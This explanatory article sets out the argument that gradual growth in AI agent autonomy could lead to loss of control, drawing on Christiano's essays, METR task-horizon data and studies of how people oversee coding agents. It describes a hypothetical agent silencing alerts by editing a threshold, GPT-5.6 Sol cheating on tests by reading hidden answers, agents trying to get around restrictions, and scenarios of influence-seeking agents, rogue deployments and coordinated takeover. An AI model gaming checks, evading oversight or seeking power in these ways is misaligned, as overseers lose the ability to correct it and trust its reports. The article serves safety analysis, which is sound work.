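# Loss of control through gradually increasing AI autonomy

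## What is the argument that small increases in autonomy could end in loss of control?

An AI agent is an AI model that does a task by choosing and taking a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser, a programming environment or an email account. Developers and their customers have been giving agents longer tasks, more access and less supervision, mostly in small steps and for sound commercial reasons. One argument in AI safety research is that these steps could add up to a point where people could no longer correct agents that pursue something other than what people want, even though nobody decided to hand over control.

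Experts disagree widely about how plausible loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 specialists, records that some consider it implausible, either because AI will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Others think outcomes as bad as human extinction are possible. The general worry goes back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The worry that control could be lost gradually is much newer, and its best-known statement dates from 2019.

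### The terms

A program that compares the trains to Lyon, buys a ticket and moves a meeting to fit the arrival time is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only lists the trains is not. An agent's *autonomy* is how far it acts without a person approving or checking its steps. The program has little autonomy if its owner must confirm every payment, and more if she only sees the receipt. Bengio and colleagues include low human oversight in their definition of an agent, but it helps to treat oversight separately here because the gradual argument depends on oversight changing over time.

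*Tool reach* means the systems, accounts, money and permissions an agent can act on. The ticket-buyer can waste a few hundred euros with a prepaid card, but the same model can do far more damage with the login to a company's bank account.

An agent's *task horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task would take a skilled person, not the agent. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though each may take the agent ten minutes or a whole night.

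An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues something other than what its developer or user intends. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. During training, the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching that place had produced the same behaviour, so the researchers could not have told from good scores which goal the agent had learned.

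By *loss of control*, Bengio and colleagues mean that nobody controls a general-purpose AI system, or several of them, any longer, and that people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. Most participants in the current debate can accept this definition. An agent that deletes a customer database does not qualify, because the company can switch it off and restore a backup. Copies of an agent running on thousands of machines that nobody can locate probably would. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and now heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, said in a Toronto lecture that after an AI takeover, anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

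*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If it took fifteen years, governments would have time to adjust through several rounds of legislation, whereas most parliaments would not get through one bill if it took four months.

### The eight steps

Spelled out, the argument runs like this.

1. Agents manage longer tasks. Task horizons have to keep lengthening, and they have to do so on real work, with its half-stated aims and surprises, as well as on tests that a program can mark.
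2. People give agents more authority. Delegation has to pay even after the cost of the agents' mistakes, and those who hold back have to lose something by it. Bengio and colleagues describe pressures of this kind: firms expect a lasting advantage from adopting early, and limits on access and permissions cost time and money.
3. Oversight thins. The amount and difficulty of agents' work has to outgrow people's capacity to check it, and whatever replaces human checking, usually another AI model, has to leave gaps of its own.
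4. Some agents do things nobody intended. This asks for very little. Training only has to be imperfect, and with enough agents at work even rare lapses will turn up somewhere.
5. Some agents come to pursue lasting aims that need power. Here the demands jump. A shortcut on one task is not an aim. The agent has to pursue the same thing across many tasks and settings, extra resources or access or influence have to be useful for it, and training has to have failed to remove it. Researchers call the resulting behaviour power-seeking.
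6. These agents gain a foothold that is hard to remove. They need somewhere to run and the means to keep running. That could be a rogue deployment, a set of agents operating without human knowledge or permission, or it could be a perfectly official role on which so much depends that nobody will pay the price of ending it.
7. AI development speeds up and passes to AI. Agents have to do most of the research that produces their successors, so that faults can carry over from one generation to the next while the time for noticing them shrinks.
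8. Attempts at correction fail. People have to notice too late, or fail to agree on what they are seeing, or find that the means of correction run through the systems they want to correct. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's account of the second possibility. If a government moved to shut AI systems down, those systems could recruit human allies and muddy events, until an ordinary person could not tell an AI problem from a government or a technology company abusing AI.

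Bengio and colleagues reach a similar list through a different analysis, in which loss of control requires three things at once: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. Longer tasks belong under capability, unintended behaviour and lasting aims under propensity, and authority and thin oversight under environment. The gradual argument adds that this environment develops through a long series of ordinary business decisions, most of them made before anyone has evidence of a harmful propensity.

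The argument does not require every item on the list. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, said that almost any single element of his story could be removed and some risk would remain. For instance, a foothold might come after the automation of AI research instead of before it. But the argument depends much more on lasting aims than on the other items. Without them or some substitute, it describes the familiar problem of unreliable software.

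### One company's coding agent

The first four steps are easiest to believe from the point of view of a company going through them. A hypothetical company with twelve engineers sells appointment software to dental clinics. In January it gives a coding agent some small bugs to fix, and an engineer reads every line of each proposed change before accepting it. By the end of April the engineers have accepted 400 changes and found no serious fault in any of them. Meanwhile, in step 1, the agent's developer has released a new version that can build a whole feature that would take an engineer two days.

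Reading the agent's work now takes up a third of the engineers' week. The company decides to accept small changes unread if they pass the automated tests, since anyone can undo such a change in minutes. In June the booking system fails at three in the morning, and the clinics wait four hours for an engineer to wake up and approve a repair that the agent had ready almost immediately. The company then lets the agent release repairs at night. In August it gives the agent a budget for cloud servers, because the agent keeps stopping to ask for test machines that cost less than the time people spend answering. Each of these decisions is an example of step 2, and it is hard to say which one a sensible manager should have refused.

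By autumn the agent writes more in a day than the engineers can read in a week. In step 3, the engineers check one change in twenty and a second AI model screens the rest. The screening model catches some mistakes that tired people used to miss, and every quality measure the company tracks has improved.

Step 4 happens in November. The agent has a standing instruction to keep the number of alerts down, and one alert goes off when too many appointments fail to save. The agent raises the threshold in a settings file, and the alerts stop. The tests pass, the screening model finds nothing wrong with the edit, and the edit is not in the sample that people read. Three weeks later, a clinic complains about lost appointments. The company restores the threshold, adds a rule about alerts and keeps the agent. This is reasonable too, because the agent has saved far more than the lost appointments cost.

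Nobody has lost control of anything at this point, but the evidence did not support each grant of authority. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on a failure rate after *n* trials with no failures is about 3/*n*, or 0.75% for 400 clean changes. A failure rate that high would mean one serious fault every five weeks or so at January's pace of 25 changes a week, and seven or eight every week at 1,000 changes a week. The 400 changes also came from an earlier version of the agent, which had no budget to spend and had an engineer reading every line. The company three times used this record from close supervision to justify looser supervision.

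Dropping the agent has also become harder. In January the company would have lost only a few bug fixes. By November nobody on the staff has read most of the code, so they would struggle to maintain it without the agent.

In his 2023 talk, Christiano raised a further difficulty with this correction. If the agent's developer hears of such incidents and trains against them, the next version may learn not to tamper with measurements, or it may learn only to avoid tampering in ways that people are likely to detect. Both lessons fit the training data, and he said it was unclear which one training would produce. If it produces the second, the ordinary mishaps of step 4 could turn into something like step 5.

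### Christiano's 2019 essay

The argument, in roughly this form, comes from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong. Christiano thought failure would probably look different from what he called the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He described an alternative in two parts.

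The first half of the argument is about measurement. Some goals are easy to pursue by trial and error because one can soon check whether an attempt worked. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that succeed. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice requires understanding the question, and no quick score can replace that. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their actual control over resources. Machine learning is trial and error on a very large scale, so it makes people much better at pursuing the easily measured goal in each pair and only somewhat better at pursuing the other.

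For a time this looks like success. Profits rise, complaints to the police fall, and people really are getting richer. When a measure stops reflecting its purpose, somebody notices and corrects it. But corrections get harder as the systems grow more complicated, until they too have to be found by trial and error, again with some measurable target. In the end corporations make their profits by manipulating consumers, and police forces produce a sense of security by hiding their own failures. Christiano, who described this as going out with a whimper, expected real disagreement among thoughtful people about whether things were going well or badly, and he doubted that there would be "any discrete point" at which everyone recognised the failure.

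The second half concerns systems that seek influence. Training searches through a vast number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. If the search came across a system that understood its situation and aimed to expand its own influence, that system would score well too, because scoring well is how a system gets deployed and trusted. Christiano wrote that he did not know how often this would happen. He was worried because influence is useful for many different goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before any system was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

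Influence-seeking systems would be hard to weed out once present. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest and helpful, then seeming honest and helpful becomes the best way to gain influence. An influence-seeking system would therefore behave much like a good one early on, and the dental company's agent would have the same record whichever kind it was. Christiano expected some failures along the way, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs. Such a failure might serve as a warning shot, serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. He added that people who are good at stopping small failures early may never see a medium-sized one, and without it they may not accept the expense of a real remedy.

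The process ends when society can no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack. This is the "bang" in Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like". In a quieter version, military leaders give an order, nothing happens, and they discover that their means of responding have the same defect.

In 2023, Christiano explained why many AI systems might fail together. While takeover is impossible, every system does best by behaving well, even if it would prefer not to, because people or other AI systems would stop any system that misbehaved alone. When takeover becomes possible, it becomes possible for all of them at the same time. He compared this to a coup, where each officer's choice depends on what he expects the others to do. He called these outcomes speculative and put their plausibility in the tens of percent.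 The argument requires systems that share a flaw and respond to the same opportunity, which is much more than step 4 provides.

### Sudden and gradual loss of control

The older view still has defenders, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the institute says it expects AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, including science and war. Its evidence comes from narrower fields such as the board game Go, where programs went within about a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

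If events went that way, steps 2 and 3 would hardly matter, because a system that far ahead would not need anyone to have given it a cloud budget. In the gradual account, many systems are involved instead of one, and people have already handed over most of the relevant authority by the time anything goes visibly wrong. People who expect a sudden loss of control will therefore care most about what happens inside a few laboratories before release, while those who expect a gradual one also have to care about procurement rules, access rights and who reads the logs at ordinary companies, such as one that makes dental software.

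The two accounts differ more about the route than about the outcome. In the comments under the 2019 post, Carl Shulman objected that its wording led readers to imagine a catastrophe without any forcible seizure of power, and cited a news article as an example. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the end state. He said that what he meant by influence included control of the military, and that the gradual period might seem quite short to an onlooker. Wei Dai replied that the stereotyped image was also still quite plausible, for example if a large stock of computing hardware were already available when the last missing idea was discovered.

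Shulman also doubted that the in-between condition could last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would soon lose everything else. This is a good objection to the idea of slow drift over decades. It is a much weaker objection to the first three steps, which require only a few years of routine delegation and don't depend on the in-between condition lasting.

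Christiano has since moved towards the faster story. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. His main short-term worry is that AI development is itself becoming automated. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano had already written in the 2019 essay that with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations would look more like the caricature, with the same basic problems arising inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. The small grants of authority would still occur, but over months and to research agents within one company. Researchers disagree about how fast takeoff will be. Of two whom Patel (2026) brought together in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, one put the chance of AI surpassing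 every human expert before 2029 at about 20% and the other at more than 50%.

One version of the argument does not require AI systems to have lasting aims or footholds, so it does not need steps 5 and 6. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control decays. The first half of Christiano's essay describes something close to the passive kind. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this kind could be permanent "without any coordinated power-seeking", because AI replaces people throughout the economy, culture and the state. Correction fails in this version because people no longer do the work that once gave them a say, so the problem would remain even if a test showed that no agent had hidden aims.

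## How long and how widely can agents now work on their own?

Step 1 requires agents to manage longer and longer tasks. Most of the evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, especially its graph of the task horizons of successive models. These horizons have grown in two years from a few minutes to about two working days. But the graph measures something fairly narrow, and since the spring of 2026 it has not worked well for the strongest models.

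### How METR measures a task horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a certain kind of program, take a person a few seconds. A 56-minute task is to work out the rules for converting data from one format to another from examples, then convert the data. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run thirty times faster. Software scores all the answers.

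The researchers then timed skilled people, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person took one hour and another took four, it counts as a two-hour task. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

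Next, the models attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and the researchers counted each attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent they fitted a curve that gives the probability of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p* = σ(*β* · (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The fit finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the term in brackets is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

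If *β* is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula reduces to *p* = *h* / (*h* + *t*). An agent with a 16-hour horizon then has an 80% chance of succeeding at a four-hour task, a 50% chance at a 16-hour task and a 25% chance at a 48-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* between about 0.8 and 1.

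The same curve would put this agent's 95% horizon at 50 minutes and its 99% horizon at less than 10 minutes. Nobody has measured either figure, because METR would need many more short tasks to do so. But a company that lets an agent release fixes at night, with nobody checking them, should care much more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its current estimates, explains that a big job is not a long task if many people could split it up. A thousand one-hour maths problems, for example, do not make a thousand-hour task. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

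A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still consistently succeed at some and fail at others. METR looked at how OpenAI's GPT-5, which then had an estimated horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From five minutes to sixteen hours

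METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, enlarged the collection to 228 tasks. The table shows its estimates for models up to Claude Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 estimate comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the last row is METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
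| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

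METR's doubling time for horizons is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. About 105 days is a reasonable middle figure for recent models, and it roughly matches the table, where horizons doubled four times in the 13 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview.

Even people who track these numbers professionally have been too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came in February. Cotra did not take the exact number literally, but no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress.

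Kwa and colleagues used one working month, about 167 hours, as a milestone, partly because new employees often begin to be useful after about that long. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings. At 105 days per doubling, agents would reach a one-month horizon in 355 days, around March 2027. Using METR's fastest and slowest doubling times gives a range of ten to 22 months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was mid-2029, though they noted that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would bring it forward to about 2027.

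This calculation assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the one before, which isn't true everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with results from 26 models and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in 2024 and early 2025 probably came from models passing through this easier range. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it, and the pace has hardly dropped since then.

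The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. METR treats its figures for how long tasks take humans as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, allows for uncertainty in those figures, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons themselves would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 16 hours could then be anywhere from seven to 37 hours.

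### Why the measurements are breaking down

To find where a model's curve crosses 50%, researchers need tasks that it fails about half the time, and they are running out of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has human completion times for only five of those 31. The whole set has just five tasks of 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 could already solve 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR has warned on its web page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

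This is why the intervals in the table get so wide. If a model solves nearly every task, one or two long tasks determine where the curve falls, and a single badly written task can move the estimate by many hours. Building better tests is slow because each new task may require paying several experts for days or weeks of work.

Cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then created a second measurement problem, because nobody knows how to score a run in which the model cheats. METR (2026) found more cheating in this model's runs than in those of any other public model tested with the same basic setup. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some runs, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem. A later section discusses why models cheat.

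METR estimated the time horizon in three ways, depending on how it treated runs in which the agent cheated. Counting cheating as failure, its normal rule, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, but it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

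The normal rule probably gives too low a number, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success must overstate what the model can do honestly, although that number could be more relevant to someone worried about what it can get done by any means. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. Based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, it concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report, though METR says it changed no conclusions at their request.

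If a company had promised to add safeguards once its models reached a 40-hour horizon, it could not have told in June 2026 whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached that threshold.

METR had already said in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter, that the enlarged collection was nearly exhausted. A LessWrong commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* doubted that the original measure would be worth maintaining for much longer. New measures, such as using AI to judge difficulty or collecting data from ordinary use, might show how much AI speeds up research, but not whether a horizon is longer than 200 hours.

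Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November, warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks than before, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. It also includes more open-ended tasks, on which the models did considerably worse.

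### Tidy tests and messy work

The dispute about step 1 is mostly about these open-ended tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, as calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear criterion for success. At the dental software company, someone might just ask for "a better reminder system". An engineer would first have to find out which clinics were unhappy and why, and later judge whether the new system was any better.

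In 2019, Christiano contrasted goals that are easy to measure with goals that are hard to measure, and there is reason to expect agents to lag behind on the second kind. Developers improve agents largely through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that works best when a computer can check the answer at once, as in maths and much of programming. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good.

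METR's November results fit this expectation. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative tests, Newsroom America reports, and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

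Agents can fall short of that standard and still save a lot of time. METR's winter report describes an experiment in which AI from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source programmers. In a follow-up with newer models, the programmers seemed to work meaningfully faster. METR could not say how much faster, partly because some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The report also links to a METR note finding that many code changes that pass a popular automated benchmark would not be merged into the projects they were written for.

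The most detailed figures on real work come from inside OpenAI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters are badly wrong. He estimates that METR's method would have given the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). He says the gap is growing every month.

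Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is his extrapolation from scores on Epoch's index, not a METR measurement, so it may be wrong by a wide margin. But the comparison looks so extreme for at least two more substantial reasons.

One possible reason for the gap between METR's and OpenAI's figures is that METR times people who are new to the project. On a small set of tasks from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If OpenAI measures its tasks by how long they take its own experienced staff, familiarity with the project would explain a factor of five to 18, still leaving a large gap of between seven and 27 times.

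The second reason is the demand for 80% success. On METR's tests, the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. At OpenAI, it is roughly ten to 20 times shorter: agents complete almost half of tasks that take two to four hours, but reach 80% only at around 12 minutes. Their success rate falls quite slowly as tasks get longer, and they fail at many short ones, so the kind of task seems to matter more than its length. Some requests may also be impossible as stated, which would lower the success rate at every length and make agents look worse than they are.

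Forecasters most need to know whether the gap between tests and real work stays the same or keeps growing. If it is a fixed factor of 133, or about seven doublings at 105 days each, performance on real work would be roughly two years behind the tests and would improve just as fast. Kwa and colleagues found some support for a steady gap. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate as on tidier ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

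Those messier tasks were still marked automatically, however, so they can't settle the question. Naam's evidence for a growing gap comes from actual work, but for OpenAI it covers only June to October, and it rests on the same extrapolated comparison. Some very large projects, though, have gone better than the measured horizons would suggest. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into something a machine can run), jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, and both projects had unusually precise specifications, so they are weak evidence of how well agents would handle a request for a better reminder system.

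Step 1 of the argument about losing control depends on horizons continuing to lengthen on the tasks people actually give agents, not on agents being able to manage a year of vague work. Even Naam's figures show horizons lengthening at OpenAI, though much more slowly than in the forecasts. If he is right about the pace, people have more time to improve their oversight before agents can do most of a company's work.

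### Ability, access and permission

A long time horizon does not give an agent access to anything. In METR's tests, the setup supplies the tools and contains any damage the agent does. Outside the tests, an agent's ability, what it can reach with its tools and its permission to act without approval can each change separately. At the dental software company, only the new version in spring lengthened the agent's horizon. The cloud budget in August extended what the agent could reach with its tools. When the company let the agent release repairs at night, it stopped requiring a person's approval for a job the agent could already do.

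One of the three can also be high while another is low. A weak agent with the password to the customer database could do more damage than a very capable one that has no internet connection and works on a copy of the code. METR's horizons also leave out how widely people use agents, because METR doesn't count a thousand short tasks as one long task. A thousand copies of an agent with a one-hour horizon can touch more systems in a day than a single copy of an agent with a one-month horizon.

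There seems to be no public record like METR's graph for the tools agents can use, so anyone studying their access in practice must rely largely on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the company had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This doesn't show how often agents succeed at such tasks, and the 46% success rate on much shorter ones suggests that a few days is near the upper limit.

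OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and write more code and run more experiments as a result. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, but agents do much of the work in between. According to METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI monitors its internal agents extensively and has reported the model's attempts to get around restrictions.

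According to Udinmwen, coding agents for some of the heaviest users among AI researchers run up computing bills as high as $23,000 a day. A person whose agents do that much computing in a day can hardly have approved each step they took, though this does not mean that the agents can spend the money as they like.

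## Why do people give agents more authority, and does oversight keep up?

There is good evidence for step 2, at least in programming, where people who use agents a lot let them do more without asking. The evidence for step 3 is more mixed. People look at a shrinking share of what agents do, but experienced users also supervise differently from beginners, and automatic checks catch many things that people miss. Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell these agents and want customers to feel safe leaving them unsupervised.

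### Three pressures to delegate

Agents get more done when they don't have to wait for people. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode another AI model, not the user, decides whether each action can go ahead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who use it ship about 25% more code changes. These customers may already have been faster, so auto mode may not explain the whole difference. But if it does, a company that uses it ships as many code changes in four quarters as a more careful rival ships in five, which puts pressure on the rival to adopt it too.

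AI developers are under the same pressure. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that an effective slowdown of AI development would probably be good, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up.

People also give agents more authority out of habit. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests for permission. They can be critical when there is something worth reading, and they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. But most requests concern routine commands, and an engineer who has approved 300 harmless ones has little reason to study the next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Many users turn off some or all of the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and by June 2026 nearly half of the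 people who run Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval.

The third pressure is that checking the work can take longer than doing it. Suppose a feature takes ten hours to write and two to review. An agent that writes ten times as fast cuts the total from twelve hours to three, two of which are review. An agent that wrote the feature instantly would save only one more hour. The team can save the same hour today by reviewing less carefully, in one hour instead of two.

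This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is 10/12 and *s* is 10, so the job goes four times faster, and speeding up writing alone can never make it more than six times faster. Anthropic has run into this limit, with human code review becoming a bottleneck as its agents produced more code.

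In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a figure of about 80% for his company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* explains that such numbers are hard to interpret because they depend on whether one counts single-use scripts, and because nobody knows how to convert them into a gain in speed.

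It isn't a good measure of authority either, because an engineer who reads and accepts every line has delegated only the typing. The volume of code is more worrying for oversight. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but somebody still has to read the code, and the engineers don't have eight times as many hours to do it.

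### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes what people did with its agents in late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers studied whole Claude Code sessions, including a sample of about 500,000, and 998,481 single actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People use Claude Code mostly for programming. The single actions covered many more uses, but the researchers couldn't connect one action to the next. To protect privacy, Claude classified the records and the researchers did not read them.

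Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

These two changes are consistent if experienced users have switched from approving each command to watching the agent as it runs. Beginners who review every command have already rejected the bad ones, so they have little left to interrupt. Users who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and it advises governments not to require approval of every action.

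This reading is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people are watching for danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering. The users in this comparison all signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

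Anthropic found that the longest runs also grew. The turn length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly while the number of users doubled. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it. It also thinks current models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

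Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On complex tasks it did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. This is useful when an agent is trying to do the task correctly, but it would not protect against a misaligned agent, because the agent decides when to ask.

Among agents built by other companies, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both numbers are upper limits, because Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. Oversight is therefore weakest on complex tasks, where mistakes are hardest to spot. However, only 0.8% of all actions looked irreversible, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions came from security tests.

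Watching agents instead of approving their actions gets harder when one person runs several at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, up to June 2026. About 29% of the OpenAI employees who used it had five or more agents working at once at some point in a single week. The top 1% of employees had about 71 hours of agent work per day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. Some of that work must happen while they are asleep and can't interrupt it. Most people outside the company still ran one agent at a time, and even the median OpenAI employee had agents running for only two and a half hours a day.

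### How well people check

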